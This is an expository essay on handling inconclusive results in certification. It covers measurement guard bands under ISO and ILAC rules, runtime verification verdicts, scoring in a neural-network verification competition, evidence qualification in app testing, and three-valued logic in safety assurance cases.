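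Verdicts based on such cut-offs can contradict one another. In an example from Esteves and colleagues, a statistician compares the averages of three groups. The probability that the first is higher than the second is 70.1%, and the probability that the second is higher than the third is 72.5%, but the probability that both are true is only 48.3%. Someone who accepts anything above 70% and rejects anything below 50% would accept each statement separately and reject the two together. A rule based on a single range of uncertainty can't do this. (Esteves and colleagues also describe a more complicated set of costs that gives consistent verdicts.)

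The bigger problem with replacing verdicts altogether is that many people rely on the same certificate, and they could lose different amounts from a wrong decision. With a verdict, each of them can see what the evidence has established and weigh it against their own possible losses.

Someone who prefers probabilities could instead give the evidence less weight when some of it is missing. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) suggests raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, with a lower power when the evidence is less complete. At a power of 0.5, a ratio of 100 becomes 10. This weakens favourable and unfavourable evidence alike, so it treats the gap as neutral. But someone has to choose the power, and at any fixed power above zero, enough favourable evidence will still produce a high ratio. A maker with excellent results on dry roads could then win acceptance without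 testing its brakes in the wet.

Decision theory also does not always require a precise probability for everything. In *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans, 2012), a person can accept a bet, reject it or leave it unresolved. Accepting a bet commits the person to taking it, while rejecting it means only that taking it would be unreasonable. Lack of information is a legitimate reason to leave a bet unresolved. But a person who is offered an unresolved bet must still take it or let it pass, just as a certifier with an undetermined verdict still needs a default action.

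### Using "undetermined" to stall

Whoever benefits from the default has a reason to keep a product undetermined. If the product can stay on sale in the meantime, its maker gains by delaying tests or losing records of failures. The proof about removing evidence doesn't address this problem, because it rules out only false acceptances. If the product must stay off the market, a critic or competitor can block a good one by repeatedly asking for another study. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), which proposes a similar rule for public statements by machines, warns that people can manipulate how often a system declines to decide, including to escape responsibility.

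Fixing the lists in advance makes stalling harder. If the certifier has published list S, a critic who wants another study has to say which condition it bears on. If the evidence already establishes that condition, the critic has to show that this evidence is unsound. Deadlines make it harder for makers to stall, especially if the default decision goes against a maker that controls the missing evidence and doesn't produce it. For example, the second product in the expected-utility example might stay on sale for a year while its maker runs the test, then come off the market if the maker has no result by then.

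Deadlines can deprive customers of safe products. A small manufacturer may miss a deadline because the laboratories are fully booked, as some makers of child seats warned in 2024.

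## Inconclusive results in measurement and product inspection

Factory inspectors have worked with inconclusive results for decades. The standard ISO 14253-1 covers parts whose dimensions must stay within a limit, such as a shaft that has to fit inside a bearing. The inspector knows the shaft's diameter only from a reading that may be slightly wrong. The first edition, ISO's *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (1998), divides readings into three zones. Readings in one zone show that the part conforms, readings in another show that it doesn't, and readings between them, close to the limit, don't show either.

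The width of the middle zone depends on how far the reading could be from the true value. Engineers express this as a standard uncertainty, *u*, and usually double it to get the expanded uncertainty, *U*. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within *U* of the reading about 95% of the time.

### A shaft with a 10.00 mm limit

Suppose a shaft may be at most 10.00 mm across, and the gauge has an expanded uncertainty of 0.04 mm. Under the 1998 rule, a reading below 9.96 mm shows that the shaft conforms and a reading above 10.04 mm shows that it doesn't. Any reading in between is inconclusive. A shaft that reads 9.94 mm passes, because its true diameter is probably between 9.90 and 9.98 mm.

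If the inspector gets the same reading from a gauge with twice the uncertainty, the range runs from 9.86 to 10.02 mm. That range includes the limit, so the verdict becomes undetermined. The shaft may be as good as before, but the inspector knows less about it. For any given reading, greater uncertainty can change a pass to an undetermined verdict, but never the reverse.

### The supplier and the customer

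The standard also covers what happens when a supplier and a customer disagree about a part in the middle zone. Uncertainty counts against whichever of them is trying to prove something. A supplier who wants to show that a shaft is good needs a reading below 9.96 mm, and a customer who wants to send it back as defective needs one above 10.04 mm. (Courts and regulators also assign a burden of proof, with much higher stakes.)

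Suppose the supplier reads 9.98 mm and the customer, with an equally good gauge, reads 10.02 mm. The supplier can't prove that the shaft conforms, and the customer can't prove that it doesn't. A dealer who buys such shafts to resell has to accept them from the maker but can't prove to the next buyer that they conform. ISO advises suppliers and customers to agree in advance how to handle such cases.

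Either side can improve its position by buying a better gauge. If the supplier's expanded uncertainty were 0.01 mm, a reading of 9.98 mm would prove conformity.

OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the international guide also known as JCGM 106, gives the example of police using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a speed limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. A driver measured at 104 km/h was probably speeding but gets no ticket.

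### From a fixed margin to a probability

A guard band is the gap between the limit and the closest reading to it that an inspector will accept. The 1998 rule made this gap as wide as the expanded uncertainty. A shaft measured at 9.96 mm then has about a 2.3% chance of being too large, and the chance is smaller for lower readings.

In the current edition, published in French as ISO's *Spécification géométrique des produits (GPS)* (2017), the default rule is that a part conforms if the probability that it meets the specification is at least 95%. For a single limit, this is more lenient than the old rule. The guard band shrinks to about 0.033 mm, so a shaft measured at 9.963 mm now passes instead of being undetermined.

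ISO made the change to keep the risk constant. When a part's upper and lower limits are close together compared with the uncertainty, the true value could lie beyond either one. With the old margin, the risk at the edge of the conformity zone could then rise from 2.3% to about 4.6%. Under the new rule, it is 5% in both cases.

ISO deliberately bases the 95% on the measurement alone, leaving out anything the inspector already knows about the parts. That knowledge can matter a lot. A shaft that reads 9.98 mm has an 84% chance of conforming if the reading is the only information. But suppose it comes from a machine whose shafts average 9.90 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, the same as the gauge's standard uncertainty. The best estimate is then halfway between the reading and the average, at 9.94 mm, and the chance that the shaft is too large is only about 1 in 90,000. This assumes the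 machine is still working as usual, but an unexpectedly high reading is a reason to check whether it has drifted.

### Simple acceptance

Many inspectors use a simpler rule, called simple acceptance, which passes a part if its reading is within the limit. It is also called "shared risk" because the supplier and customer both bear the consequences of mistakes. A part that reads exactly at the limit passes even though it has a 50% chance of being out of specification.

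ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, also describes a scheme with four outcomes, which splits the middle zone at the limit into a conditional pass and a conditional fail. The table shows how the different rules apply to the shaft when it is measured with the original gauge.

| Reading | Chance the shaft is too large | Simple acceptance | 1998 three-zone rule | Four outcomes |
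|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.94 mm | 0.1% | Pass | Conforms | Pass |
| 9.98 mm | 16% | Pass | Undetermined | Conditional pass |
| 10.00 mm | 50% | Pass | Undetermined | Conditional pass |
| 10.02 mm | 84% | Fail | Undetermined | Conditional fail |
| 10.06 mm | 99.9% | Fail | Does not conform | Fail |

The risk of a wrong decision is usually lower than 50%, since few parts from a good production line fall right at the limit. In one of OIML's examples, the gap between the upper and lower limits is eight times the standard uncertainty, and the production line is centred between them and rarely makes a bad part. For every 1,000 parts made, simple acceptance then lets through about one bad part and rejects about 15 good ones.

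Simple acceptance gives no such protection if the measurement can be arbitrarily poor. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the United Kingdom's accreditation service, UKAS, uses the example of a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1 and a reading of 0.5. Under simple acceptance, the item passes whatever the uncertainty, because the reading is within the limits. The item almost certainly conforms if the standard uncertainty is 0.1, but the chance that it conforms is 37% if the uncertainty is 2 and 8% if it is 10.

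Customers sometimes ask a laboratory to ignore uncertainty and say that they accept the risk. UKAS replies that a customer can't accept an undefined risk, and it doesn't allow accredited laboratories to report verdicts on that basis. Laboratories can still use simple acceptance if they also set a maximum uncertainty. The inspector of the shafts could agree to pass any shaft that measures up to 10.00 mm, provided the expanded uncertainty is no more than 0.04 mm. The worst-case risk of wrongly passing a shaft would still be 50%, but the customer would know the limit on the measurement uncertainty.

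### Why laboratories dislike having no answer

The four-outcome scheme has more labels than the three-zone rule but needs no more evidence. Its advantage is that it gives the customer some kind of answer. ILAC's first guidance, from 1996, didn't allow a verdict when the range of uncertainty included the limit. According to Uematsu (2020), in *ILAC G8 Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity 改定について*, the guidance spread less widely than its supporters had hoped because this restriction was inconvenient.

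Labels beyond pass and fail don't always change the decision. The testing company Kiwa sorts results into four classes, then accepts the two within the limit and fails the other two. This amounts to simple acceptance, except that Kiwa marks the doubtful passes. The mark is still useful to a customer who reads it, because it identifies the parts worth measuring again.

UKAS gives an example of a rule with an "undetermined" verdict, for electronic components called Zener diodes. The laboratory accepts a diode if its probability of conforming is at least 95%, rejects it if the probability is 90% or lower, and otherwise sets it aside as undetermined. This may be a sensible way to sort cheap components, but rejection is much weaker than a finding that the diode does not conform, since a rejected diode could have a 90% probability of conforming.

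Measuring an undetermined part again can show whether it meets the limit if the errors vary randomly from one reading to the next. The average of four independent readings has half the uncertainty of one, so an average of 9.97 mm would pass the shaft if all of the gauge's uncertainty were random. The inspector has to use all the readings, though, because a supplier who keeps measuring until one reading is low enough will eventually pass some bad shafts.

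### What guard bands cost the producer

Producers object that guard bands make them throw away good parts. OIML's example of a resistor factory shows how expensive this can be. Each resistor must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms, but the machine isn't very precise, and about 10% fall outside the limits. The factory tests the resistors with a meter whose expanded uncertainty is 0.08 ohms, and applies a guard band of 0.02 ohms. The table compares this guard band with no guard band and with the full guard band of the 1998 rule, using the same assumptions.

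| Guard band | Accepted, per 100 made | Bad resistors accepted | Good resistors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.02 ohms | 84 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.08 ohms | 66 | Fewer than 0.1 | 25 |

With the narrow guard band, nearly half of the 16 rejected resistors are good. Widening it to 0.08 ohms catches about one more bad resistor per 100, but the factory has to scrap another 18 good ones. That makes sense only if letting a bad resistor through does nearly 20 times as much harm as scrapping a good one. A bad resistor could easily do that much harm in a pacemaker, but probably not in a toy radio.

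The buyer can lose from false rejections too. When a laboratory reports that a company's measuring instrument has failed, the company has to investigate the products it made with that instrument, and ILAC points out that this can lead to expensive recalls.

Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, call the choice of rule a business decision. Evaluating the uncertainty is a technical job, but deciding how much risk to take depends on what each kind of mistake costs. UKAS gives the extreme example of a gold miner sorting ore, who keeps any sample with at least a 0.5% chance of being dense enough because missing gold is so costly.

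### Setting the limit from the risk

Producers can avoid some of the waste by deciding how many bad parts they can accept and then working out how wide the guard band must be. In another of OIML's examples, a manufacturer makes ball bearings that may wobble by at most 2 micrometres. About 4.2% of them wobble more than that, and the manufacturer wants no more than 0.1% of production to be bad bearings that pass inspection. The expanded uncertainty of the measurement is 0.5 micrometres, and a guard band about 0.65 times that is enough, so the manufacturer accepts readings up to about 1.7 micrometres.

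Under this rule, good bearings that fail inspection make up about 7.5% of production. (OIML's formula gives a share of all bearings made, although OIML describes the figure as a share of rejected bearings.) With a guard band as wide as the full expanded uncertainty, the figure would be about 13%.

This answers much of the producer's objection, but it depends on knowing how the production line behaves. The guarantee also applies only to the average. ILAC warns that an instrument can pass a rule with a 2% average risk even though its own chance of being out of specification is close to 50%. A company that buys a million bearings may reasonably care only about the average, but someone whose safety depends on one part has more reason to ask about that part's reading, especially if it was near the limit.

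A better gauge reduces both kinds of mistake. In OIML's example of the centred production line, cutting the measurement uncertainty to a fifth lowers false acceptances from about 0.1% of production to 0.04%, and false rejections from about 1.5% to 0.07%.

### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

All of these rules assume that the inspector knows how uncertain the measurement is. OIML assumes that all recognised significant systematic errors have been corrected, but this doesn't account for unrecognised ones. Suppose the shaft gauge reads 0.08 mm too low and no one has noticed. A shaft with a true diameter of 10.02 mm will typically read 9.94 mm and pass, with a calculated risk of only 0.1%. The readings would not reveal the error, and a wider guard band would help only if it happened to be wide enough.

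The assumed distribution of errors can also change whether a product passes. UKAS gives the example of a motor oil sample that a laboratory accepts if it is at least 60% likely to have the right viscosity. If the errors are assumed to follow a bell curve, the probability is 66% and the oil passes. If the uncertainty estimate rests on very few measurements, a distribution that makes large errors more likely is more appropriate, and the probability drops to 59%, so the oil fails.

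The supplier rule also gives suppliers a reason to understate their uncertainty. A supplier with a reading of 9.97 mm can't prove conformity if its expanded uncertainty is 0.04 mm, but can if it claims 0.02 mm. Customers who want to return parts have the same incentive. ISO (2011) deals with such disputes in a separate part of the standard, because the two sides may disagree about the uncertainty even if they agree about the rule. A customer can check a supplier's claimed uncertainty by sending the supplier a part that a better laboratory has already measured.

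Some inspections don't produce a measurement. To test packaging, a laboratory might drop a wrapped glass bottle from about a metre and see whether it breaks. The laboratory can state the uncertainty of the height and the temperature, but not of the result "unbroken". UKAS likewise considers it meaningless to calculate an uncertainty for an inspector's judgement that a fabric has faded "moderately". It suggests testing the inspector on samples whose correct grades are known and reporting how often the inspector gets them wrong.

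## Inconclusive results in software verification

Software checks can be inconclusive even when every observation is exact, because people can watch a program run for years without seeing what it will do next.

In runtime verification, engineers check a program by watching it run. They write down a rule that the program must obey, and a tool turns the rule into a monitor, a small program that reads events as they happen or from a log. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts for such a monitor. Their rules use temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words like "always", "until" and "eventually". Given the log so far, a rule is:

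- *true* if it will hold however the log continues,
- *false* if it will fail however the log continues, and
- *inconclusive* otherwise.

### Two rules and one log

Suppose a train's computer records seven events, and a monitor checks two rules after each one.

| Event | "The door never opens while moving" | "The alarm eventually sounds" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train starts | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
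| 2. Train stops | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 3. Door opens | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 4. Door closes | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 5. Alarm sounds | Inconclusive | True |
| 6. Train starts | Inconclusive | True |
| 7. Door opens | False | True |

The result for the door rule is still inconclusive after six events without a violation. No number of such events could confirm the rule, because the door could open at the wrong moment on the next journey. The seventh event permanently refutes it. The fifth event permanently confirms the alarm rule, but a log without an alarm can never refute that rule, because the alarm might still sound later.

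Some rules can be either satisfied or broken while a program runs. For example, the rule "the door stays shut until the driver releases it" is satisfied if the driver releases the door while it is still shut, and broken if the door opens first. Bauer and colleagues use a similar rule to argue that a monitor with only two verdicts is misleading, because its users need to know whether the program has satisfied the rule or could still break it.

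The verdict also depends on how much the claim covers. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) distinguishes a complete record from one that covers only the beginning of a longer run. If the claim is only that a train's door stayed shut while the train was moving on Tuesday, a complete log of Tuesday can confirm it. Similarly, a certifier can sometimes establish that a batch met its limit without establishing that the product does.

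### Rules that no log can settle

No finite log can confirm or refute the rule "every request eventually gets an answer", because a late answer might still come and a new request might go unanswered. As Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart noted in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), engineers often need rules like this, and a monitor that always returns "inconclusive" isn't much help to them. They proposed splitting that verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The rule is presumably false while a request is waiting and presumably true once the program has answered every request so far.

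This is useful to an engineer watching a live system, but a certifier should be careful with it. The door rule would be "presumably true" for any log without a violation, even one with a single event.

Adding a deadline to the rule is often better. A log can refute "every request gets an answer within ten seconds", and it can prove or refute "the alarm sounds within an hour of departure". The 2011 paper extends the three verdicts to rules with clock times.

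Engineers can also give the monitor a model of the system. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes a monitor that considers only the continuations its model allows. If the model of the train includes a lock that keeps the door shut while the train is moving, such a monitor can report that the door rule is true before the train has left the station. That verdict depends on the assumption that the lock works. The monitor also checks the log against the model, so it would detect the door opening while the train was moving, but only after giving the wrong verdict.

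### Logs with gaps

Monitoring slows a program down, so some systems switch it off from time to time, as Bartocci (2013) describes in *Monitoring with uncertainty*. Networks also lose messages. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor which treats a log with missing messages as complete can miss a violation or report one that never happened.

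A monitor that skips gaps in the train's log can miss a real violation or report a false one. If the log reads "train starts, gap, train stops", the monitor would report that the door stayed shut on this journey, although it could have opened and closed during the gap. If the log reads "train starts, gap, door opens", it would report a violation, although the train may have stopped before the door opened.

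*Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitor that handles a gap in the log by keeping track of everything that could have happened during it. For example, a monitor might check that a train's doors stay closed while it is moving. If the train could be either moving or stopped after the gap, an open door is a possible violation. If the log shows a door opening on the moving train before the gap, the violation is certain, whatever happened during the gap.

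This works only if the monitor can detect the gap, for instance because the computer numbers every event. Bartocci also discusses ways to estimate the probability of a violation when part of the log is missing. As with missing test runs, the estimate depends on an assumption about why the gaps occurred.

### Proving safety and finding faults

A monitor checks only the runs that actually happen, while program analysis is used to reason about all the runs a program could have. There are usually far too many to examine one by one, so analysts approximate them.

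An over-approximation of a program includes everything the program can do, along with some things it can't. If nothing in it breaks the safety rule being checked, the program doesn't break that rule either. A violation is inconclusive because it may involve something the program can't do.

An under-approximation includes only things the program can do, but not all of them. Ordinary testing is an example. Any fault it finds is real, but finding none does not prove that the program has no faults.

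Suppose a program reads a number *x* between 0 and 10 and outputs *x* × (10 − *x*). A simple over-approximation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Since *x* and 10 − *x* both lie between 0 and 10, the output must lie between 0 and 100. The true maximum is 25. The calculation overshoots because it ignores that *x* and 10 − *x* can't both be 10. For an under-approximation, a tester runs the program with *x* = 0, 5 and 10, and gets 0, 25 and 0.

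| Claim about the output | Highest value by intervals | Highest value in tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 120 | 100 | 25 | Proved |
| Never above 40 | 100 | 25 | Unknown |
| Never above 20 | 100 | 25 | Refuted |

The analyst can settle the middle claim by splitting the range of *x* into four equal parts and repeating the calculation for each. The calculated upper bound then drops to 37.5, which proves that the output never exceeds 40. Ten parts bring the bound down to 30, but no number of parts will bring it down to exactly 25. This method therefore can never prove the claim "never above 25", even though the claim is true, and an analyst who keeps splitting the range will eventually run out of time.

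### How a competition scores "unknown"

Tools that analyse neural networks face the same problem on a much larger scale. A typical claim they check is that no tiny change to an image will change the label a network gives it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 such tools did on 3,373 claims in the main part of the contest.

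A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and scored zero if it answered "unknown", crashed or ran out of time. Under these rules, guessing raises its expected score only if the guess is more than about 94% likely to be right.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 claims correctly, left 208 unresolved and got one wrong. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 correct answers and none wrong.

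The table shows four tools' results on 1,080 claims about small text classifiers. Each claim is that a classifier still recognises a sentence, such as a question about whether a chatbot is human, after someone has reworded it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the claim with an over-approximation, and returns "unknown" if both fail.

| Tool | Right | Wrong | Left open | Points |
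|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 1,080 | 0 | 0 | 10,800 |
| SuperSimple | 823 | 0 | 257 | 8,230 |
| SobolBox | 203 | 0 | 877 | 2,030 |
| NeuralSAT | 963 | 86 | 31 | −3,270 |

NeuralSAT gave far more correct answers than SobolBox but scored much worse because of the penalty for wrong answers. That penalty is limited, since a negative total on one set of claims counts as zero in the final ranking. NeuralSAT finished fourth overall despite 94 wrong answers. The scoring also penalizes false proofs and false alarms equally, although a certifier would usually worry more about a false proof.

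#### Proofs that nobody checks

A tool that reports a claim as false must supply a counterexample, which is an input that violates the claim, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. A tool that reports a claim as true doesn't have to supply a proof, and it gets full points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

The verification tool SobolBox searches sampled inputs for the most extreme outputs. If none of them violates the claim being tested, it can report that the claim is true. This treats a null result as a proof, and the tool's own description calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". On 21 claims about image-generating networks, SobolBox got points for nine "proofs", although no other tool proved more than eight. It also gave two wrong answers.

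Another tool in the competition, ACT, got full marks for reporting that all 200 claims about one type of image classifier were true. The overall winner proved only 123. ACT may have the best method for these networks, but its score can't establish that, because the set's designers had removed most of the claims that had counterexamples. They warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

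#### What a time-out leaves open

Time-outs, like missing test records, lead to worst-case bounds. In one evaluation of an image classifier, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images. It proved that the classifier would keep the correct label under small changes for 60.3% of the images, and ran out of time on 14.3%. The true share of images that would keep the correct label is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%. The published "certified accuracy" is the lower figure, which counts every time-out as a failure.

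### Evidence from the wrong device

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't help if it is about something else. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?*, found this problem in app tests at the Chinese payments company Ant Group. In one test, a mechanical arm brought a phone close to a payment terminal, and the phone was supposed to open a certain page. Every command ran successfully, and an automated judge marked the claim about the phone as a PASS. But the judge had looked at a screenshot of the terminal. The phone's own screenshot showed its home screen. (The test as a whole failed for another reason, which hid the mistake.)

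One solution is to decide which evidence qualifies before judging what it shows. The evidence must come from the right device and the right attempt, and be capable of supporting the full breadth of the claim. A screenshot of a success page can show that the page appeared, but not that any money moved. Only qualified evidence can support PASS or FAIL. Otherwise, the claim is labeled as uncertain or as blocked by the device, the test environment or the testing agent.

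The researchers first tried this on 2,304 artificial claims about payments in which different transactions reused the same identifiers. An AI model received all the records and the full rules for matching them. It wrongly passed 160 of the 1,532 claims that should not have passed, and recognised only 76% of those that should have. When the researchers also told the model which records belonged together, it wrongly passed five and recognised 99%. An ordinary program that followed the matching rules made no mistakes, but this shows only that it followed the rules correctly, because the same rules determined the right answers.

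The researchers then ran 40 tests on real devices, with two claims each. The system agreed with the reference labels on 76 of the 80 claims. It passed all 27 claims that deserved a PASS, but also three that reviewers had marked as blocked, so one in ten of its passes was wrong. Two of these three came from a test in which a device had reported that its set-up failed. The instructions for reviewers didn't fully specify whether such a failure should override what appeared on the screen later. Only two of the 80 claims were real failures, so the study provides little evidence of how well the system recognises a broken app.

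The comparison with other methods also went wrong. Liu and colleagues had planned to give an AI model the same written rules as their system, but by mistake they gave it only a code identifying the rules document. The model got 65% of the claims right. After the correct answers were known, they tried again with the full rules and their system's source code, and the model got 96% right but wrongly passed two claims. They accept that the field study doesn't show their system to be better than a well-informed model. They have not released the data, so outsiders can't check the results.

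The paper points out that a system that never returns PASS is "trivially safe". The paper therefore reports both how many good claims the tested system recognised and how many bad ones it let through.

### Releasing software with open questions

Software teams release programs with open questions every day, usually without serious harm. They would release almost nothing if they had to wait for a definite verdict on everything. Even the best tool in the competition left 6% of the claims undecided, and a time-out may reflect the tool's limits more than any property of the network.

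This is a good argument against treating "unknown" as "unsafe". Releasing a photo app with unknowns can be a sensible default because the team can withdraw a bad update within hours. The argument is weaker for train doors, although a monitor can help. Most runtime verification systems can also run corrective code when a program breaks a rule, so an operator could put a train into service with the door rule unproved and have a monitor apply the brakes as soon as the door opens. But the monitor can react only once the door is open, which may be too late for someone leaning on it.

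The argument also doesn't justify recording an unknown as a pass. In another of the Ant Group tests, the final screenshot should have shown a QR code but showed a menu without one. The automated check confirmed only that the screenshot had been taken. The record listed the original status as "blocked" and the final status as "pass", with a request for review. A manager who only counted passes would not have known that the result still needed review.

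### What a proof about a model leaves open

A proof covers only the model that the tool analysed. One set of claims in the competition is about whether a controller keeps a small drone stable. To make the problem easier, the designers replaced the equations for the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. Two tools settled all 80 claims, proving 68 of them. The proofs apply to this substitute model, so a safety case that used them would need separate evidence that the real drone behaves the same way.

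Rounding creates a smaller gap, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round their numbers. A claim that is true by a tiny margin on paper can therefore fail on a real machine. The organisers changed their rules this year to deal with such cases. If they run a tool's counterexample and it falls short of violating the property being checked by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but they don't use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also involves rounding, and that a very close case could come out differently on another computer.

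A counterexample is easier to check on the real system than a proof is. If a model of a drone becomes unstable under some input, engineers can give the real controller the same input and see whether the drone becomes unstable too. If it does, the claim that the drone is stable is false. If it doesn't, the test suggests that the model is inaccurate for that input, but the engineers still don't know whether the drone is stable under every other condition.

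## How doubt passes through a structured safety argument

A proof that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable supports a claim about the real drone only if the simulation resembles it. An assurance case writes out connections like this one, so that a certifier can see what each conclusion depends on. Engineers start from the claim they want to establish, called the top claim, and break it into smaller claims until they reach ones that evidence can support directly. A small case for a drone might look like this:

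- Top claim: the drone stays stable in winds up to 40 km/h.
  - Subclaim: the controller keeps a computer model of the drone stable in those winds.
    - Evidence: a proof from a verification tool.
  - Justification: the model moves like the real drone in those winds.
    - Subclaim: it does so in winds up to 20 km/h.
      - Evidence: flight records.
    - Subclaim: it does so in winds from 20 to 40 km/h.
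      - Evidence: none yet.

The justification explains why the subclaim supports the top claim, and people often leave it unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, illustrate the danger of this with a wartime story about Abraham Wald. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Its data came only from planes that had returned from missions, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Wald realised that the higher fuselage count was not a reason to armour the fuselage, because planes with heavy engine damage had crashed and were missing from the data. He advised putting the armour where the returning planes had no holes.

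### Kleene's three values

After reaching a verdict on each of the smallest claims, a certifier has to combine the verdicts. The logician Stephen Kleene gave rules for doing this with a third value, undetermined, alongside true and false. Under these rules, the certifier treats each undetermined part of a combination first as true and then as false. If the result is the same in every case, the combination takes that value, and otherwise it is undetermined. Worst-case bounds on missing test results use the same idea.

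| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | Undetermined | Undetermined | True |
| True | False | False | True |
| Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Undetermined | False | False | Undetermined |
| False | False | False | False |

"Not" swaps true and false and leaves undetermined unchanged.

The rules can be too cautious because they evaluate one combination at a time. "The model is accurate or it is not accurate" has to be true, but if the model's accuracy is undetermined, the table makes the whole statement undetermined too. But if the verdicts on the parts are right, the rules never produce a definite verdict that the evidence doesn't support.

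### When the justification fails

Suppose engineers discover that the computer model moves nothing like the real drone. They have lost their reason for thinking the real drone flies well, but it may still do so. If the case joined the subclaim and the justification with "and", the top claim would be false even if the drone flew well.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose a separate rule for justifications. Most of them work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. Under their rule, the conclusion takes the value of the supporting claims if the justification is true, and is undetermined otherwise. (They call the third value "uncertain".)

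| Supporting claims | Justification true | Justification false or undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Undetermined |
| Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| False | False | Undetermined |

Bloomfield and Rushby disagree about the bottom left cell. In their system, a false subclaim leaves the conclusion "unsupported", because the subclaims may be sufficient for the conclusion without being necessary.

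The right rule depends on whether the justification also shows that the subclaims are necessary. For example, if an accurate model of the drone becomes unstable in a 30 km/h wind, the claim about the real drone is false.

### Strong knowledge

Hafver and colleagues let a certifier mark one of the smallest claims true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. They judge this by four criteria:

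- Direction: the evidence consistently points one way, there is enough of it, it is representative, and someone has actively looked for evidence against the conclusion.
- Interpretation: the meaning of the evidence is uncontroversial, and someone has looked for hidden biases and assumptions.
- Source: the people who supplied the evidence are trustworthy and have no conflict of interest, or a trusted outsider has verified it.
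- Method: the method is a recognised one and the testers applied it correctly, or independent experts have approved a new one.

All four conditions must hold. Evenflo's side-impact tests of its booster seats would probably have failed on source, because the company tested its own product, and on method, because almost any seat could meet the pass mark.

When knowledge about a claim isn't strong, a certifier can still treat the claim as an assumption if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. The assurance case can also require another party, such as the product's operator, to do this. If none of these is possible, the claim stays undetermined.

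### The crack detector

Hafver and colleagues demonstrate the method on a machine-learning tool for finding cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. Nobody has tested this directly, so they substitute a testable claim, that the tool finds as many cracks in a set of test images as experts do. The justification is that experts' performance on images represents their performance in person.

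| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The tool matches the experts on the test images | True |
| The test images resemble those from real inspections | True |
| The images cover at least the areas planned for close-up inspection | Assumed, because someone can check it |
| Experts might find more cracks in person than in images | Undetermined |

The last row is a defeater, a specific doubt that would break a step of the argument if it were true. Because the defeater is undetermined, the justification is undetermined too, and the doubt passes up to the top claim. The tool's excellent results on the test images can't remove this doubt.

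If an investigation found that experts see more cracks in person than in images, the justification would become false, but the rule would still leave the top claim undetermined. That seems too weak, because a tool that only matches experts looking at images would then be worse than experts on site. If the difference were large enough to matter, the top claim would be false.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to think it false. Hafver and colleagues handle such differences by where they place a defeater in the argument. Here, engineers could move the finding out of the justification and use it to challenge the top claim directly.

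The example is an illustration with assumed results, and Hafver and colleagues say that they have not yet tested the method on real cases.

They also remark that any undetermined claim or defeater will make the top claim undetermined, but this is not always true under their own rules. If a drone is known to crash in light winds, the claim that it is stable in both light and strong winds is false, even if nobody has tested it in strong winds. Likewise, suppose a drone can land safely after a motor failure if either its remaining motors can hold it up or its parachute opens. Once engineers have established that the parachute works, they don't need to know whether the motors are sufficient. The remark would be correct in a different three-valued logic, devised by Dmitry Bochvar, in which a compound claim takes the third value whenever any of its parts does. It is also correct in the common case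 where every part is needed and nothing has been refuted.

### Replacing the third value with a probability

The rule for justifications can be turned into a formula. If A is the supporting argument and B is the justification, the probability of the conclusion C is:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

Suppose P(A) is 0.95 and P(B) is 0.6. The first term is then 0.57. The second term is 0.2, half the 40% chance that the justification fails, on the assumption that C is then as likely to be true as false. The total is 0.77.

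But if the justification fails, the argument gives no information about C, so there is no particular reason to choose 0.5. Leaving that 40% open gives a range from 0.57 to 0.97. (The two ends are Shafer's belief and plausibility.)

Hafver and colleagues say the formula could help show which doubts matter most, but they warn against using it because a single number suggests more precision than the knowledge supports. A case with a perfect justification and a P(A) of 0.77 could get the same score as one with stronger evidence but a weaker justification. The maker of the first case would need better evidence, while the maker of the second would need to check whether the evidence is relevant.

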